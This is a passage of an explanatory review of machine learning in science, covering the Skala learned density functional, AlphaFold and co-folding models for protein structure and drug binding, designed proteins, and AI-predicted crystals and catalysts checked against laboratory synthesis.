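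Among the eight functionals compared in detail, Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 subsets. But its error on the relative energies of different 60-atom carbon cages was 8.2, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, and its error on problems chosen to expose self-interaction was 12.7, compared with 8.7 for the best hybrid. Some newer functionals have lower reported overall errors, including a local hybrid with a neural network at 2.47, but their training data included parts of GMTKN55. Luise and colleagues removed most of the overlap between Skala's training data and the test molecules, which makes its score more convincing.

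### How much computation does it need?

Skala makes a fast kind of DFT more accurate, not faster, and it saves computation by removing the need for a hybrid functional. Luise and colleagues timed the part of the calculation that differs between functionals. On a graphics processor, Skala's time was within 30% of r²SCAN's. On an ordinary processor, Skala took about twice as long for small molecules, but the difference shrank for larger ones. They report that hybrids need 3 to 6 times as much computation as Skala. The saving on a whole calculation is smaller, because the other parts take the same time with any functional.

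Skala may not save computing time on small molecules. According to Microsoft Research's August 2026 announcement of the wider release, *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, hybrids take more computing time than Skala on a graphics processor only above about 1,000 orbitals. Skala calculations are also a little less reliable. About 1.1% of them failed to converge at the first attempt, compared with at most 0.11% for the other functionals.

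The August release made Skala available in CP2K, a widely used open-source program for simulating molecules and materials, and Microsoft is working with the developers of four other programs. This removes one of the practical obstacles DM21 faced. However, *skala 1.1*, Microsoft Research's page for the model, says that Skala "is not a production model" and advises researchers to test it further before relying on it.

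### Transition metals, solids and excited states

Luise and colleagues included only 35 examples from their transition-metal set in Skala's training data, all of them single atoms or pairs of atoms. They accurately describe its results on metals as on par with those of established functionals, but at least one hand-built functional did better than Skala on each of five sets of metal compounds outside the training data. On the bond energies of metal dimers, Skala had the largest error of the nine functionals tested, 9.3 kilocalories per mole, even though some of those dimers were in its training data.

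In The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft’s Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations*, the CP2K developers, who work closely with Microsoft, describe themselves as the first group outside the company to confirm Skala's benefits. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, then tested it on solids, which were absent from its training data.

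Skala was very accurate for ice. Across 13 crystal forms, its average error in the energy holding the molecules together was 1.16 kilojoules per mole, or 0.28 kilocalories, compared with a more accurate quantum method. This required a large set of orbitals. With a smaller set, the error was 21 kilojoules per mole. Skala was less accurate for the dimensions of ten other crystals, including diamond, silicon and magnesium oxide. It underestimated all ten, by 0.07 ångströms on average, or roughly 1.6%. This suggests that Skala overestimates how strongly the atoms in these solids bind. Pototschnig and colleagues suspect that the lack of solids in the training data contributes to the error.

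Trushin and Kühne tested excited states, in which absorbed energy has moved an electron to a higher orbital. For 12 small molecules, Skala's average error was 0.17 electronvolts (eV) for singlet excited states and 0.06 eV for triplets, compared with 0.41 and 0.26 eV for the best conventional functional in each case. But the hybrid functional PBE0 better predicted the energy difference between the two states, with an error of 0.09 eV against 0.18 eV for Skala. PBE0 underestimated both energies by similar amounts, so its errors mostly cancelled. This is a practical problem for any improved functional, because chemists often rely on cancellations that a more accurate method can disturb.

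### Band gaps

A material's band gap is the smallest energy that frees one of its electrons to carry current. It determines whether the material is a metal, a semiconductor or an insulator, and which colours of light it absorbs. Simple functionals are known to underestimate it. Pototschnig and colleagues compared Skala with 22 other functionals on the same 15 semiconductors and insulators, using measured crystal dimensions and gaps. The table shows some of the results in eV.

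| Functional | Type | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | LDA | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| PBE | GGA | 1.18 | −1.18 |
| SCAN | Meta-GGA | 0.96 | −0.95 |
| Skala, inner electrons mostly included | Learned | 0.43 | −0.37 |
| Skala, inner electrons left out | Learned | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| HSE | Hybrid | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| PBE0 | Hybrid | 0.40 | +0.29 |
| ωB97M-rV | Hybrid | 3.49 | +3.49 |

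PBE's average error for band gaps is about as large as silicon's band gap of 1.1 eV. Skala cuts the error by almost two thirds and is about as accurate as the better hybrids. This improvement was not guaranteed, because a functional that is accurate for molecules can be inaccurate for solids. ωB97M-rV, a close variant of the best hand-built functional in the molecular tests, overestimates the gaps by about 3.5 eV.

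Skala's good result depends on how the calculation treats the inner electrons. Many programs for solids save time by replacing the inner electrons with a simplified potential, which raises Skala's error to 0.78 eV. Skala was trained on densities that included the inner electrons of light elements, so leaving them out gives the network unfamiliar inputs. The fixed crystal dimensions also help, because Skala itself predicts slightly smaller crystals, which would have somewhat different gaps.

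Band gaps are an imperfect test of how close a functional is to the exact one. In the original Kohn-Sham scheme, the gap between the filled and empty orbitals would differ from the true band gap even with the exact functional. Hybrids, SCAN and Skala use a generalized scheme that can reduce this difference. The 15 materials are also fairly easy cases, because none is a strongly correlated oxide such as cobalt oxide, an insulator that simple functionals predict to be a metal.

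### Strong correlation and the hardness theorem

Skala's error is a quarter of B3LYP's on the 183 ordinary molecules in the atomization test, but only 12% lower than B3LYP's on the 17 strongly correlated ones. Luise and colleagues improved Skala's results for three of the 17 (boron nitride, B₂ and C₂) by letting the spin-up and spin-down electrons separate in ways the true ground state does not allow. Chemists have long used this workaround with ordinary functionals, and Skala has not removed the need for it.

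Schuch and Verstraete's theorem concerns functionals that work for every density, so Skala's success on common chemistry does not contradict it. The 17 molecules are small enough for ordinary computers to calculate their energies very accurately with higher levels of coupled cluster, which is how chemists obtained the reference values. Skala's errors on them are therefore not evidence of the barrier, and more likely come from gaps in its training data or from information that its seven inputs leave out.

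The theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, so a conflict could appear only in large, strongly correlated systems. For instance, a functional as fast as Skala that stayed accurate for ever larger Hubbard models, whatever the magnetic field at each site, would overturn what most theorists believe about QMA. Accurate energies for the iron-sulfur clusters in enzymes would be far more useful to chemists but would be weaker evidence against that belief, because those clusters may be easier than the worst case. Luise and colleagues say that producing enough accurate reference data for strongly correlated systems will require scientific and computational advances.

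## What did protein structure predictors solve?

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, learned from laboratory measurements of proteins, whereas the surrogates in the last two sections learned mainly from quantum calculations. For most natural proteins, it can predict the final shape of the amino acid chain, often about as accurately as an experiment. It does not predict how the chain folds into that shape, how the folded protein moves, or which shape of an arbitrary chain has the lowest energy. Newer models also predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein, but most are much less reliable for combinations unlike those in their training data.

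### Which folding problem?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known amino acid sequences.

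Researchers had long hoped to calculate a protein's shape from physics. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is energy adjusted for the effects of heat and disorder. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) explains that using this idea requires a reliable formula for the energy and an efficient way to search for its minimum. The NP-hardness proofs are about this search.

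AlphaFold solves a narrower problem. Jumper and colleagues trained it to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of measured structures, which are not always the lowest-energy states of chains on their own. For example, some proteins fold only around haem, an iron-containing molecule. AlphaFold can predict the folded shape of such a protein even though haem is not in its input, presumably because similar proteins in the archive have haem attached.

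The opinion article *Protein folds vs protein folding* separates predicting a protein's final fold from explaining how the chain reaches it. How the folded protein moves is a third question. Many proteins change shape as they work. Some transport proteins, for example, open first on one side of a cell membrane and then on the other. A drug designer may need to know what share of the time a protein spends in each shape. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) found that a recent model predicted structures accurately but gave the wrong proportion of each in nearly every case.

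### From related sequences to a structure

AlphaFold relies on evolutionary evidence about which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. For example, if a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may weaken the protein, and a second mutation that reverses the other can repair it. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of such pairs are close together in space.

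The prediction then goes roughly like this:

1. The program searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein and lines them up, so that each column holds the same position in different proteins.
2. A network with 48 blocks works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the target. Patterns of joint change in the first table update the second, which gradually builds up information about distances.
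3. The network updates these pairs in groups of three, because the distances have to fit together. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart.
4. A second network converts the tables into a structure. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a score for how accurate its position is likely to be.

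DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version described here, on structures that the PDB had released by the end of April 2018 and on structures that an earlier trained network had predicted for about 350,000 other sequences. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. The trained network takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search.

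Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 improves it only slightly. AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with non-identical chains.

### The 2020 blind test

Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP try to predict newly measured, unpublished protein structures from their sequences. In the 14th contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure so that a few poorly predicted parts don't dominate the result.

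The contest covered only 87 protein domains (compact units that fold more or less independently), so Jumper and colleagues also checked 3,144 chains whose structures were newer than the training data and had no close match in it. The typical error was 1.46 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to judge the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

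### Learned physics or a library of folds?

Researchers disagree about what AlphaFold learned. One possibility is that it learned some of the physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested this by removing the related sequences from its input. They gave AlphaFold a protein's own sequence with each candidate structure and used its confidence scores to rank the candidates. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The energy formula in Rosetta, a widely used protein modelling program, scored 0.760.

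Without related sequences or a candidate structure, however, AlphaFold could not find the right structures. Its predictions scored 0.408 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, meaning a score that is best near the true structure, not a literal physical energy. They also conclude that it needs related sequences to find the region where that score is best.

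Many of the 133 proteins were probably in AlphaFold's training data, so the network may simply have scored familiar shapes higher. Roney and Ovchinnikov partly addressed this by repeating the test on proteins from the 2020 contest, where AlphaFold ranked candidates better than every method entered for that task. But a new protein can have a known fold, so familiarity could still explain the result.

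In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the internal representations of electric charge in three folding networks without changing the amino acid sequence. When they gave two neighbouring strands the same charge, the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms apart. Giving helices opposite charges brought them closer together. This is good evidence that the networks use chemistry and don't just look up whole sequences. It doesn't show that they calculate forces, because a learned rule that opposite charges tend to be neighbours would have the same effect.

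The other explanation is that AlphaFold is extremely good at matching sequences to known folds. Sargsyan and Hsu cite an analysis in which Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues point out that the PDB already contains nearly every shape that a single protein domain takes. On this account, AlphaFold usually works out which known shape fits the sequence, then adjusts the details. *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning* also credits this nearly complete library, along with the abundance of known sequences.

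The best evidence for the library explanation comes from fold-switching proteins, which change between two quite different folds. For *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold. According to Lee and Porter's summary, the success rate was 35% for 92 proteins whose alternative folds were in the training data. AlphaFold succeeded on one of seven proteins whose alternative folds were not in the training data.

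Seven proteins are too few to prove much, but a retraining experiment gives stronger evidence for the same conclusion because the experimenters controlled what was in the training data. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's network on data that left out the alternative shapes. The new version, CFold, still predicted 57% of these shapes correctly, mostly where the change in shape was small or moderate. It consistently failed on the fold-switching proteins.

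Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree, arguing that AlphaFold can predict alternative folds from evolutionary signals when given small clusters of related sequences. Lee and Porter ran 12 of these clusters, for two proteins, through CFold, and none of the 1,200 resulting structures matched the experiments. This is a fair reply for those two proteins, but CFold has different weights from AlphaFold and may be worse at using small clusters.

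KaiB, a protein in the internal clock of certain bacteria, is especially hard to reconcile with the physics explanation. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts KaiB's switched fold and misses its ground-state fold, which an accurate energy function should favour. Mehta also blurred and weakened the network's weights to see how its predictions broke down. The predicted contacts in ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, were lost in the same order as in laboratory experiments, but the network still did not predict KaiB's ground-state fold.

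The two explanations are compatible, and cases like KaiB mostly limit how widely the physics explanation applies. AlphaFold seems to be good at scoring how well a chain fits a shape, at least among shapes similar to known ones, but it relies on evolutionary information and familiar folds to find the shape.

### Why folding is still NP-hard

AlphaFold may have learned an approximate energy function, or it may match sequences to known folds. Neither explanation conflicts with the proofs that general folding is NP-hard. An energy function would let it score a candidate structure quickly, but the hard part is searching through the candidates, and AlphaFold's search usually fails without related sequences. Matching would be of little use for a chain whose shape is unlike any known fold.

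The hardness proofs cover all of the roughly 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, while the databases hold only a few billion natural sequences. Besides measured structures, AlphaFold could use evidence from evolution about which mutations a natural protein can survive.

For natural proteins, AlphaFold replaced a computation that nobody could carry out in practice. The general problem is as hard as it was before.

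### Adding a drug molecule

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and designers want to know exactly how the drug molecule sits in the protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and rivals such as Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predict the structure of the protein and the molecule together, which researchers call co-folding. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives AlphaFold 3's success rate on a standard benchmark as 80.5%, or 93.2% if the user specifies the pocket. Success means placing the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) gives a success rate of about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program, when the user specifies the pocket.

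A new drug has no evolutionary relatives, though, so the models lose one of their best sources of information. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein-molecule complexes that the PDB released after the cutoff for the models' training data. The paper compared each complex with the most similar one in the training data, based on both the pocket and how the molecule sits in it.

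All four co-folding models tested became less accurate as this similarity fell. They usually still found the right pocket but put the molecule in it the wrong way. They did better with molecules that appear in many proteins in the archive, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to improve results on the unfamiliar ones.

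High scores can therefore be misleading when a benchmark contains well-studied proteins. In a blind contest on antiviral drug targets, several co-folding entries had success rates above 80%. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that a simple method of fitting each new molecule onto the known positions of similar ones reached about 70%. Most of the co-folding models' success in the contest could have come from the same information.

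*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found a similar drop for peptides, short chains of amino acids. Every co-folding model did substantially worse on complexes unlike its training data. HADDOCK, a conventional docking program, made a high-quality first prediction for 73.7% of these complexes. But it started from the shape the protein takes when the peptide is already bound, which a drug designer usually won't have.

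### Altered binding sites

Masters and colleagues tested whether four co-folding models respond to physical changes in a protein's binding pocket. They started with the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold it. In one test they replaced every amino acid touching the ATP with glycine, the smallest one, which removed nearly all of this attraction. All four models still placed the ATP in the same position. In another test they filled the pocket with 11 bulky phenylalanines. The predictions changed more, but two of the models still placed the ATP inside the pocket, and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

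CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four models behaved similarly on a protein-drug complex that was not. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its most confident predictions, 78% placed the molecule correctly in the unaltered protein. With altered pockets, between 42% and 52% still put it in the same place, depending on how drastic the changes were.

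This suggests that AlphaFold 3 often identifies the protein from the rest of its sequence and puts the molecule where it usually goes. However, co-folding models produce a structure containing whatever molecules the user lists, and their training examples are complexes that did form, so they can't directly indicate that a molecule doesn't bind. Masters and colleagues also inferred from chemical principles that the molecule shouldn't bind to the altered pockets, but didn't measure whether it does. The overlapping atoms are clearer errors because they are wrong whether or not the molecule binds.

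The models do respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues attached more and more methyl groups to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested co-folding on hundreds of new structures of one viral protein. The models reproduced the positions of many molecules unlike those in their training data, which is further evidence against pure memorization. This is encouraging for chemists exploring new molecules for a protein they know well, but it is weaker evidence of how the models perform on unfamiliar proteins.

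### The developers' replies in 2026

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind and helped to develop AlphaFold 3, acknowledges that AlphaFold 3 can be inaccurate for structures unlike its training data (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In the same February 2026 announcement, the company reports that its successor, IsoDDE, raises the success rate on the least familiar group of complexes in Runs N' Poses from about 23% to 50%.

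According to Scientific American, these results especially impressed Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist outside the company, who called unfamiliar molecules "the really hard problem". If the results hold up, memorization is a weakness of particular models, and better training or design can reduce it. But the test is small. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which hosts a version of the benchmark, lists only 76 complexes in this group, so chance alone could shift a 50% success rate by about 11 percentage points either way. IsoDDE is also proprietary, as Clinical Laboratory International notes, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests with altered pockets.

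Other developers have reported less progress. *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* reviews the technical reports for two newer models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3. Both did well on several benchmarks, but their developers' own plots show low accuracy on the unfamiliar complexes in Runs N' Poses.

A designer cannot tell how strongly a molecule binds just from where it sits. Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE can predict binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods, which need far more computation. Results for publicly available models are weaker. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested two co-folding models and found a correlation of 0.588 between predicted and measured binding strength. Predicting the average binding strength for each protein's family, with no information about the drug molecule, gave 0.564. For families with little or no training data, a much simpler statistical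 model did better than both co-folding models.

### Do designed proteins work in the laboratory?

Protein designers choose a shape or function and look for a sequence that will produce it, which is the reverse of structure prediction. They don't have to solve the hard cases, because they can discard any design for which a structure predictor gives low confidence. They then test the remaining designs in the laboratory to find out how many work.

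The improvement is clearest for binders, small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, often for medical use. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, reported a method based on Rosetta. They tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target site, and a tiny fraction bound. A year later Joseph Watson and colleagues in the same laboratory used RFdiffusion, a generative model built from a structure predictor, and filtered its designs with AlphaFold 2. They tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the 475 designs bound. They reported a roughly hundredfold improvement over the earlier method.

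Success still varies widely with the target. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its design system, AlphaProteo, had success rates from 9% to 88% on seven targets and found no binder for an eighth. Success in these tests means measurable binding, which is only an early step towards a drug.

The record for enzymes is more mixed. In 2008, before AlphaFold, Lin Jiang and colleagues found detectable activity in 32 of 72 enzymes they had designed to break a particular carbon-carbon bond. In 2023, Andy Hsien-Wei Yeh and colleagues used deep learning to design luciferases, enzymes that produce light. Only 3 of their first 7,648 designs worked, and 2 of 46 worked in a later round aimed at a different starting molecule. The two studies targeted different reactions and required different amounts of activity to count as success, so these numbers don't show that design got worse.

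Generative models have also produced working proteins by learning from natural sequences. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes artificial lysozymes (enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls) and a fluorescent protein only distantly related to known natural ones. Designing an enzyme for a new reaction is harder than designing a binder because the enzyme has to lower the reaction's energy barrier as well as hold a molecule. A predicted structure of the protein at rest doesn't show how high that barrier is.

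## Can predicted materials be made, and are they useful?

Learned interatomic potentials can check the stability of millions of hypothetical crystals, and the best ones agree closely with density functional theory (DFT) about which are stable. Laboratories have had much less success making these crystals. In a test from November 2026, researchers tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Eight formed, and three of those were already known. The calculations failed mostly because they leave out some effects, especially the tendency of similar elements to swap places. A compound that forms still has to be useful, and models predict some useful properties fairly well and others hardly at all.

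### The convex hull

A crystal is thermodynamically stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Take two elements, A and B, and measure all energies per atom relative to the pure elements, so that pure A and pure B are both at 0. Suppose chemists know one compound, AB, at −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a program proposes another, A₃B, at −0.15 eV. A₃B has less energy than the pure elements, so it may look stable. But its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over, with an average energy of

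(2 × −0.40 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.20 eV per atom

This is lower than −0.15, so A₃B would release energy by decomposing. On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the line that runs through the stable compounds and marks the lowest energy any mixture can reach at each composition. A₃B lies 0.05 eV per atom above it.

If A₃B instead had an energy of −0.25 eV, it would be stable and the hull would move down to include it. This could leave other compounds above the hull. For example, A₂B at −0.28 eV is stable if AB is its only competitor, but a mixture of AB and A₃B has a lower average energy of −0.30 eV.

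A crystal on the hull may still be impossible to make. The hull includes only competitors that someone has calculated, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal, so a reaction may stop at some other compound. It also describes ordered crystals at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most inorganic solids at high temperatures, which favour disorder. If equal amounts of two elements share the same positions at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 0.08 eV, which is more than the energy advantage many predicted compounds have over their competitors.

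Crystals above the hull can also be easy to make and valuable. Besides diamond, one example is a form of hafnium oxide whose electrical polarization can be switched with a voltage, which makes it attractive for memory chips. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) puts its energy about 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable form.

### How well do models predict stability?

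*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) set up the field's standard test. A model gets the rough starting structure of a crystal it hasn't seen and must predict whether the finished crystal would lie below the hull of known compounds. The table compares an early universal potential with the top-ranked model on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in late November 2026.

| | M3GNet (2022) | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT (2026) |
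|---|---|---|
| Crystals it calls stable that are stable | 44% | 93% |
| Stable crystals that it finds | 80% | 94% |
| Average energy error, eV per atom | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Stable crystals found, relative to random choice | 2.9 times | 6.1 times |

About 15% of the test crystals are stable, so even a perfect model could do only about 6.5 times better than random choice. Models have nearly reached this limit. Riebesell and colleagues warn that a model with a small average error can still produce many false positives, because many candidates lie very close to the hull.

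"Stable" here means stable according to DFT. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the hull comes from DFT energies, so the scores measure how well a model can replace DFT in a search, not how often a laboratory could make the crystals. Riebesell and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and disorder can change whether a crystal is stable, but say including them would take too much computation for large searches.

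### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), is the largest well-known search of this kind. It generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, for instance by replacing some of their elements. A neural network picked the promising ones, DFT checked them, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

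The search found 2.2 million structures below the previous hull. Most were less stable than other new ones, which left 381,000 on the updated hull. The additions also pushed at least 5,000 previously "stable" compounds off the hull. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described the stable new structures as materials that "could power future technologies".

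Merchant and colleagues did not make any of these crystals for the paper, but they found 736 matches between their list and crystals that other groups had made. The matches are good evidence that the method finds real compounds. They don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other crystals on the list.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), two experienced materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, looked for compounds in GNoME's list that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. Their main objection is that GNoME often misses disorder, giving rare-earth elements such as terbium and samarium separate positions in a crystal when they are so alike that they usually mix at random. The result looks like a new compound but, if made, would probably be a slight variation on a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri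 also picked ten entries at random and found that every one had a known structure type. Even this small sample makes it unlikely that more than about a quarter of the list has new structure types.

They also counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list. Many of GNoME's proposed battery materials contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

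DeepMind replied that it stands by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Merchant and colleagues count a crystal as a discovery if DFT puts it on the hull, whereas Cheetham and Seshadri call it a proposed compound until someone makes it and a material only once it has a use. Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism about disorder is more serious, because it suggests that many entries don't exist as described. Even so, they consider the underlying approach sound and expect the list to contain some truly new compounds.

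### Trying to make 34 predicted compounds

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of 34 three-element compounds by trying to make them. They took the compounds, all on or close to a calculated hull, from three large public databases. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, heated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

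| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure on the hull | 6 |
| A different ordered structure, slightly above the hull | 2 |
| A disordered crystal, with elements sharing positions | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, products unidentified | 4 |

Of the eight that formed, three had appeared in earlier papers that the databases' labels did not reflect. Only three were completely new by a strict standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The count could be slightly too low, because X-ray measurements could not show whether three crystals that appeared disordered were actually ordered. Some of the compounds that failed to form by arc melting might form by a slower method.

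In these results, energy relative to the hull was only loosely related to what formed. LaNiSi₃ was 0.025 eV per atom below the hull in one database, but the sample separated into known compounds. YCoSi formed, but in a structure 0.032 eV higher in energy than the predicted one. The databases were also inconsistent, with 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one falling below the hull in one database and above it in another.

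Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for what the successes had in common. All eight were among the 11 of 34 compounds that met three criteria: they lay below the hull in one particular database, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and were predicted to remain stable when their atoms vibrated. Two learned models supplied the predictions of disorder and vibrational stability, so applying these criteria requires no new DFT calculations. The result is promising, but the team found the pattern after seeing the outcomes, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

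Earlier success rates varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a 2015 search by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family formed. The six purest products lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the calculated hull, about five times the typical margin for the eight successes in the new test. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed. The largest test, by the robotic A-Lab, led to a dispute over how many of its products were new.

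### MatterGen and the disputed compound

Whereas GNoME filters a list of candidates, Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties, such as a particular stiffness or magnetism. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on about 608,000 structures (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines the elements, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit until they form a plausible crystal.

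Zeni and colleagues count a crystal as stable if it is no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. By that generous standard, 75% of 1,024 generated crystals were stable, but only 3% lay below the hull. About 61% of generated structures matched nothing in the team's reference collection. The team reports synthesizing one material, a tantalum chromium oxide with the predicted formula TaCr₂O₆. Its measured resistance to compression was within 20% of the value the team had requested.

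*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this compound was not new. MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions. In 1971, chemists had reported a disordered crystal with the same structure and equal amounts of the two metals, and MatterGen's reference collection includes it. Juelsholt reanalysed the published X-ray data and found that the sample's metal content was about 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the old compound than to the predicted one-third tantalum and two-thirds chromium. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and affects the estimated composition.

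Zeni and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their paper describes the sample as disordered, and they had built a program to recognize disordered versions of known crystals. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, and he concedes that nobody had reported the exact predicted composition. But he points out that chemists already knew tantalum and chromium mix over a wide range of proportions in this structure, so he sees little novelty in one more. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) likewise treats the case as a sign that disorder remains difficult for generative models.

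Juelsholt's case against the compound's novelty is strong. The stiffness result is still some evidence for MatterGen because, according to Juelsholt, the training data did not include the older compound's stiffness. However, the older compound resists compression slightly better, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169, and one sample can't show how reliably MatterGen meets a request.

### Do predicted catalysts work?

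A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, and its performance depends on its surface as well as its crystal structure. In *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)*, Abed, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared calculations with measurements for two reactions: making hydrogen from water, and turning carbon dioxide into fuels and other chemicals. The team, from Meta, the University of Toronto and other organizations, used learned potentials and DFT to calculate how strongly six molecular fragments stick to the surfaces of 19,406 materials. This took 685 million simulated relaxations, in which the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement.

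Researchers made 572 samples and tested 441 electrodes, including repeats. Combining near-identical compositions left 179 different cases to compare with the calculations. Only 43 of these clearly matched a known or predicted crystal structure, so making the intended catalyst was often harder than calculating its properties.

They then trained simple models to predict the measurements from the calculated energies, and tested them on combinations of elements left out of training. For hydrogen, the predictions had an R² of 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For carbon dioxide, R² was at most 0.22 for any product and zero for carbon monoxide. Abed and colleagues say their calculations leave out the surrounding liquid, its acidity, the temperature and the design of the reactor, all of which affect the result. They expect 10,000 to 100,000 measurements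 would greatly improve the hydrogen predictions.

The hydrogen model also ranked platinum near the top, even though none of the training samples contained it. Platinum is one of the best catalysts for this reaction, so this result is encouraging. A second model, trained only on simple properties of the elements, had almost the same R² but rated about half of all the materials above platinum. The calculated energies therefore helped the first model generalize, which the R² alone did not show. The first model predicts that 436 materials without platinum or other precious metals would perform about as well as platinum or better. The team has not shown that these materials work, so they remain candidates for future experiments.

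### Recipes and breakthroughs

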